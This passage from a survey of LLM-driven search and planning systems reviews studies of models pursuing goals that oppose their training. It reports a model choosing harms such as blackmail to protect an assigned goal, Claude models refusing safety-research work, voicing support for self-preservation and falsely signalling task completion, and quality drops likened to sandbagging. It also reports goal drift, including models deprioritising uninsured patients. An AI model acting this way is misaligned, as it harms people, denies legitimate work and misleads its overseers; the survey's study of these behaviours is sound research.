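| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

AlphaEvolve's results aren't directly comparable, because it had more expert knowledge in its prompts and probably a much larger budget. On the kissing number problem, all three $20 methods still fell far short of 592, the record before AlphaEvolve, so matching ShinkaEvolve doesn't mean solving the problem. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try to write the arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, which suggests that a good starting point matters a lot for this problem.

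The comparison is also weak because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and Oved and colleagues found that single runs often rank systems wrongly. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last of the three systems when each had one run and first when each had 40. The nine-problem comparison therefore shows only that the more complicated system had no clear advantage at this budget, not that the simple methods are better.

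Changing which answers the scoring program would accept had a larger effect than changing the search method. One of the nine problems is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity, and the scoring program accepted only functions built from a few standard polynomials. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

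Better values than 0.3482 are known. Georgiev and colleagues reached 0.3216 with a different family of polynomials, and other mathematicians have announced 0.3102 using a method outside that family. In each case, people chose which functions the computer could consider. A search may find the best function in the set it is given, but the score does not indicate whether a better one exists outside that set.

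The simple methods also did well at designing quick approximate algorithms, where both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. In another test, the systems designed sequences of model calls to answer competition maths questions, and designs were chosen by their scores on 30 questions, each asked three times. The chosen designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, and a simple majority vote did better than all of them. With so few questions, the highest scores partly reflected luck, so a noisy score can mislead the search even when it has no loophole.

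These experiments used models that are now more than a year old. Stronger models may do even better with independent sampling, which would make elaborate search less useful, or they may make better use of feedback. In either case, the experiments suggest that when the goal is swapped, the search program matters less than the scoring program, the choice of allowed answers and the knowledge in the prompt.

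### Sending scores back to the model

*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) separated the effect of score feedback from that of the model's training. The study searched for mimetic operators, which are numerical schemes that simulate processes such as heat flow on a grid while preserving laws such as conservation exactly. The language model chose the general design, including how to treat the edges of the grid. An ordinary program then calculated the coefficients, and a separate verifier tested the result. The table shows how often the verifier accepted designs from each source.

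| Source of designs | Accepted | Clearly better than random? |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full scores of earlier designs | 55.0% | Yes |
| Model with a second kind of archive | 53.3% | Yes |
| Generator based on expert knowledge | 50.0% | Yes |
| Model with only the structure of earlier designs | 26.7% | No |
| Small statistical model | 23.8% | Yes |
| Model with no archive of earlier results | 16.7% | No |
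| Random search | 13.3% | |

Without a record of earlier results, the language model did not do significantly better than random search. Its training had apparently taught it little about which designs would work, which is unsurprising for such a specialised goal. With full scores in the prompt, its success rate more than tripled, to about that of the generator based on expert knowledge. This is encouraging for changing a planner's goal, because feedback seems to have made up for the model's lack of relevant knowledge without retraining.

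The evidence is not conclusive. The researchers assigned models to roles separately in each condition, so differences between models may explain part of the effect. Feedback increased the share of acceptable designs, but the best single design came from the model that saw only the structure of earlier designs, so the study gives no reason to think feedback improved the best design.

Telling the model why a particular design failed helped less than showing it a record of results. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 revisions that the model made to failed designs using a diagnosis of the fault, and 25 of 55 designs that it started afresh, which is nearly the same rate. Almost all the designs that the program could not turn into coefficients broke the same set of equations, which involve the whole design, so a small local repair would rarely fix them.

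A verifier can also return a counterexample, a specific input on which a candidate program fails. The planner can save these inputs and test later candidates on them before running the full check. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct and the saved inputs catch 95% of the bad ones. The planner still needs about 1,000 candidates on average, but only about 51 full checks. This saves a lot of time if each check takes an hour, but it doesn't enlarge the set of programs the model can write. Putting the counterexamples in the prompt, however, changes the model's prior, as VAL's error messages did in the Blocksworld loop.

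### Training the model on one target

All the systems described so far in this section keep the model's weights fixed. TTT-Discover (2026) also trains the model on the target problem while it searches. Good attempts then change the model's weights and not only its prompt, so some of the direct optimization becomes amortized.

Training the model on a problem could help when solutions are very unlikely under the original prior, because training can make useful steps more probable. But it also makes the goal harder to change. An AlphaEvolve user can start on a new problem by emptying the pool of programs and keeping the same model, while someone who has trained a model on one problem has to restore the original weights or accept whatever tendencies the training left. In the Game of 24, for example, training the largest LLaMA model on one target did not, on average, improve its performance on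 another.

Specialisation matters little to someone who wants one record-breaking object and can discard the trained model afterwards. But each new goal needs its own training as well as its own scoring program. A high score from such a system is also weaker evidence about goal swaps, because the model was trained further after the goal was chosen.

### Truth and interest

A proof checker such as Lean is about as reliable as a verifier can be, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. But it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture. If a planner's only goal is to produce a theorem that passes, selection removes the false candidates and the model's prior determines which true ones it returns, so most will probably be routine.

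A mathematician usually avoids this by first choosing a theorem they think is worth proving. The checker then tests only whether the planner has proved it. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite grid. AlphaEvolve found a small set in three dimensions, a second AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof of its size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that Lean could check.

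In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed an unexpected connection with elliptic curves, a major topic in number theory. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

A numerical score can also fail to measure what makes a result useful. AlphaEvolve's first construction of Nikodym sets in three dimensions was complicated and not the best possible, but it gave the researchers an idea for a simpler construction that improved on the best known one. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team, developed the simpler construction in a separate paper. A score based only on the size of the set would not have reflected this benefit. AlphaEvolve also found new arrangements of points on a sphere that satisfied every condition but were not an advance, because they used more points than the best known ones.

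Novelty is hard to test because a program can only compare a result with the work in its library. De Curtò and de Zarzà proved that four of their operators satisfied the required equations exactly, but their library of earlier operators was incomplete, so they do not claim to have found a previously unknown family.

A developer could add a term to the score for novelty, brevity or distance from known results, but each is a proxy that the search can exploit. For example, a long random equation may score well on novelty, and a trivial theorem may score well on brevity. Developers could also train a reward model on mathematicians' opinions, but this brings back the errors of learned evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes put such goals in the prompt instead, asking for short, readable programs, while the scoring program measured only the quality of the answers. This can make readable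 programs more common, but an unreadable program will still rank higher if its answers score slightly better.

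## Goals in the prompt that oppose what the model was trained to do

Packing cubes tightly or stacking toy blocks doesn't conflict with a language model's training. Other goals require the opposite of what training rewarded, such as a wrong answer or a plan that hurts someone. A planner could fail at these goals because the model can't break a habit, refuses the work, or accepts the work and does it badly. A developer would see failed attempts, refusals or mediocre plans in the pool of candidates.

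### Habits that are hard to reverse

Developers usually finish training a language model on example answers that are correct, tidy and conventionally formatted. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can do the opposite when the prompt asks for it. With help from language models, the researchers wrote 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Some ask for deliberate typing errors, code without comments, or ten pieces of advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Another type gives the model simple questions and specifies how many it must get wrong. The other four involve faulty questions, familiar problems that invite a stock solution, instructions that change partway through, and counterfactual premises.

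In one faulty question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their 20-day total from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The answer is 1,520, so a good reply points out that every option is wrong. The table gives some of the English scores, in percent.

| Model | All eight types | Deliberate errors | Unusual format | Wrong answers | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
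| o3 (high effort) | 76 | 88 | 68 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 60 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67 | 84 | 47 | 90 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40 | 36 | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 38 | 30 | 0 | 18 |

Qwen3-235B comes in versions with and without extended reasoning before it answers. The reasoning version was much better at producing deliberate errors, unusual formats and wrong answers, but much worse at correcting faulty questions. The same reversal on faulty questions appears in the smaller Qwen3-30B and in both models' Chinese scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model override its training, which fits the results on most types of task. On faulty questions, reasoning may instead lead the model to look harder for an option it can defend,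 though the scores alone can't confirm this.

A model that follows ordinary instructions well can still do badly on instructions that oppose its training. The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instructions that a program can check, but fifteenth on the reversed questions.

A low score can have causes other than habit. One question asks for three sentences with exactly one, two and three typing errors, so a model that writes badly on request can still fail by miscounting. Several question types have fewer than 50 questions in English, so small differences in score mean little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

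These scores qualify the earlier suggestion that a teacher who wants wrong answers for an exam can ask a planner for them in the prompt. This should work well with a strong reasoning model, but a weaker one may keep giving correct answers.

The evaluator needs the same care. Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of their language-model judges from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge for each type of instruction and explaining in detail how to score it. Without such an explanation, an evaluator in a planner could mark down the only candidate that followed an unusual instruction.

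### Choosing between a goal and a harm

Some goals conflict with the model's values rather than its habits. Values here are tendencies to choose some outcomes over others. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies what it calls a goal-harm conflict, in which a model can preserve its assigned goal only by doing a particular harm. Several well-known safety tests have this structure, including one in which a model can protect its goal only by blackmailing an executive.

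The researchers combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, and gave them all to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the simplest version, the prompt describes a conflict in a few lines and the model answers with a single letter. Let $z$ be the network's raw score for each letter. The margin $d$ in favour of harm, and the probability of choosing it, are

$$d = z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{refuse}}, \qquad P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

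The researchers also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. They fitted each set of answers to a single scale with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. The goal scale gave the right order for 99% of goal pairs and the harm scale for 98% of harm pairs. These comparisons never set a goal against a harm, so the researchers could test whether the two scales predicted the conflicts. With $G_i$ for the importance of goal $i$ and $H_j$ for the severity of harm $j$, their prediction was

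$$d_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

This formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers left out of the fitting. The goal scale alone explained 23%, and the harm scale alone 30%. The formula did almost as well when the researchers left every conflict involving a particular goal or harm out of the fitting. A formula with a separate effect for each goal and harm explained 81%, so the two scales capture much of the pattern but miss features of individual goals and harms.

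The more important the goal, therefore, the more likely this model is to choose harm over refusal. The effects of the goal and the harm add, so a more important goal raises the odds of every harm by the same factor. Suppose a new goal raises the margin by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The model would then choose a harm 28% of the time if it used to choose it 5% of the time, and 0.7% of the time if it used to choose it 0.1% of the time. Changing a planner's goal can thus also change which means the model accepts. The two goals that Jaipersaud and Creager took from earlier safety tests fall near the middle of the scale, so those tests may understate how often this model would do harm for a goal it ranks higher.

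The way a prompt presented the conflict also made a large difference. When the researchers put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, the margin became, on average,

$$d_{\text{story}} = -7.53 + 1.10\, d_{\text{bare}}$$

In the bare version, the model almost always chose harm in a conflict with a margin of 6.8, but in the story the same conflict became roughly an even choice. The order of the conflicts changed much less, so the bare version still gave a rough ranking of which were riskiest.

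Jaipersaud and Creager then used the same 94 conflicts but changed how the model had to respond and how much it had to find out.

| What the model had to do | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Read a one-page scenario and choose a letter | 37.5% |
| Read the scenario and describe its next action | 47.8% |
| Read the scenario and call a software tool | 73.8% |
| Use a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
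| Use a mailbox, with the facts shown but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Use a mailbox and find the facts first | 2.8% |

Asking for a tool call instead of a description cut refusals from about 44% of responses to 13%, and harmful actions rose by almost as much. Many planners act through tools, so a developer who tests for refusals only in ordinary conversation could underestimate how often a model like this one would do harm.

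The 2.8% in the last row is weak evidence of restraint, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. It refused in only about 13%, so about one in six of the runs that reached either outcome ended in harm. A more capable model might find the facts more often, and its rate of harm could then rise even if it made the same choices once it had them. The labels are also approximate. One of the researchers checked 30 of these runs and found that the language-model judge had labelled 25 correctly.

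All these figures come from one open model released in 2024. Another model could rank the same goals differently, give more weight to harm, or refuse regardless of the goal.

### Refusing assigned work

Models differ widely in what they refuse, even models from the same company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while another language model played the user and wrote the results of tool calls. The assistant was asked to help change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, for example by writing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to make mistaken reports of wrongdoing.

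The institute looked for sabotage and found none. A language-model grader flagged some runs, but the researchers read a selection of those and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work, while GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

The purpose of the research had the largest effect on how often the two models refused. They refused safety topics much more often than general ones, such as improving a model's mathematics. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the work would change the assistant itself or a different model. The models sometimes defended self-preservation as valid in certain circumstances. In other cases they objected that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without human approval, or that the task was too broad and would affect too many users.

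The institute chose safety topics that had drawn unusual behaviour from earlier versions, so these refusal rates don't describe research work in general. The model playing the user also sometimes made a harmless task sound worse, as when it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework. Sonnet 4.5's responses also mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the Opus version were 12.7% and 17.1%.

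Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests from the researchers during their own work. It declined to format some text because the text described the test scenarios. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, but agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. The Opus version still refused when given the same file. Sonnet 4.5 clearly could do the second task, and its decision depended on the reasons in the prompt as well as the goal.

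A refusal can be hard to notice when a planner runs unsupervised. In the institute's autonomous runs, the assistant had a tool to signal that it had finished, and both newer Claude models often used it without attempting the task. A planner that treats this signal as success would return an empty result, so a separate program should check the work.

These refusals blocked research meant to make AI safer, so developers can't assume that a model will resist only harmful goals. Developers also can't rely on refusals to stop harmful goals. Even if a model rarely fails to refuse in a single sample, selecting among many samples can amplify that rare behaviour.

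### Preferences and effort

A model that accepts a goal could still put less effort into it than into a goal it prefers. Testing this first requires finding out whether models have stable preferences about work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks. Each model had to pick one task from each pair and then do it, so its choice had a consequence.

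The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger for more capable models. Almost every model's favourite questions were those the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text models write when free to write anything. Among professional tasks, the models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate.

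The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measure this effect in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A deficit of 310 points means that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

The study measured which tasks the models chose, but not how well they did them. The researchers cut off each answer to the professional tasks after 300 tokens to save money. A model could avoid converting Roman numerals when given a choice and still convert them perfectly when required to.

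In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured quality directly. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of held-out choices.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. A panel of three language models picked the better entry without knowing what the prompt had promised. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

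| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome instead of a disliked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Promises to fund a harmful cause instead of promising nothing | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Simply asking for effort made a clear difference in 25 of them, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. The interval is consistent with a small average effect from the promised outcome, but not with one close to the effect of asking for effort.

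Entries written for harmful causes were worse than those written with no cause in the prompt, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They compare this to sandbagging, or deliberately working below one's ability, but the result doesn't show that the decline was deliberate. A harmful cause could also lower quality by distracting the model from the task or making its writing more cautious. In either case, a planner's work gets worse, and an evaluator that checks only for refusals would miss the decline.

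The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer some tasks to others, while Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a liked or disliked consequence changed how well a model did a fixed task. Neither study compares a model's work on liked and disliked tasks of equal difficulty. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research by Slama and colleagues that comes closer to this comparison. It found that preferences predicted refusal patterns and advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

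Other research also suggests that models' stated choices do not reliably predict their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questions about sharing with their moves in strategic games. The models placed more weight on the partner's payoff and on environmental outcomes in their answers than in their moves.

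Some evidence points in the other direction. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. A model might write equally good essays for two charities but give up sooner on a long search for one of them. Experiments with short pieces of writing would miss this effect, and it could matter for planners that have to try many approaches before one works.

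Preferences about tasks are most likely to affect a planner when the goal leaves the steps open. Suppose a host asks for help with a party, including writing a funny invitation and checking 80 receipts. A model with the preferences that Wang and colleagues found might suggest revising the invitation several times and quickly checking only a sample of the receipts. If the prompt or the scoring function requires checking every receipt, the model has less room to choose.

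Asking the model for more effort is also easy, but how much it helps may depend on the task, since it helped less in Everitt and colleagues' block-measuring tests.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

A model can also accept a goal, start work on it and then drift away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set the model's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. The model then received news articles and emails favoring the other goal, but none ordered it to change.

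The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the drift was 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the four models drifted from the profit goal by 0.51 to 0.93 and from the low-emissions goal by 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that told them to completely ignore the other goal reduced the drift in every case.

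Training may explain why the models gave up profit more easily than low emissions, but Arike and colleagues note that the messages on one side may have been more persuasive. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives some support to the training explanation. Its coding agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either value. The study tested three models on three pairs of values, all related to safety, so the pattern may not hold for goals such as readable code.

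Arike and colleagues tested models that are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift from the profit goal in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But several of these models drifted when they took over a fund from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently.

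Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would switch goals in the middle of a task. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without adding a message to announce the change, and recorded the next ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched.

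The 15 steps of its own work for profit in its prompt explain standard Sonnet 4.5's failure better than a bias against the new goal does. Such a bias is unlikely because the same model consistently chose low emissions in another test, where the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message asked for low emissions. The messages in the last ten steps also argued for profit, but newer models had mostly resisted such messages when their prompts contained no earlier goal.

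Arike and colleagues had found similar evidence. When they replaced the earlier steps in the prompt with one repeated token, most models drifted much less than with the real record. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, and that the length of the record matters less. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

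Some models only partly switched goals. In a longer test, the system prompt set the goal as low emissions for 32 steps and then profit. After the change, several models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they already held. A planner could make the same mistake if the goal for a half-finished party plan changed from cheap to memorable. It might add a band and fireworks but keep the party in the free church hall.

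Apparent drift can also come from an unclear goal. After taking over a fund, GPT-5-mini did not fully follow the profit goal. It followed the goal consistently once Menon and colleagues stated in the prompt that its budget included the shares already held.

Models can also keep to a goal that many people would find objectionable. In a simulated emergency department, Menon and colleagues told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models still followed the assigned goal, including the standard version of Sonnet 4.5, a model that often refused safety research in the UK institute's tests. The researchers ran each test only five times, and the models may have treated the patients as fictional. Even so, a model's refusals in one setting may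 not reliably predict which goals it will pursue in another.

Drift of this kind mainly affects planners that carry a long record from step to step, as Language Agent Tree Search does with its notes on failed attempts. A best-of-N planner has no earlier steps to copy. A developer can change the goal of a planner that keeps a record, then run it once with the record and once without. If it pursues the new goal only without the record, the model is able to pursue that goal but the record is preventing it.
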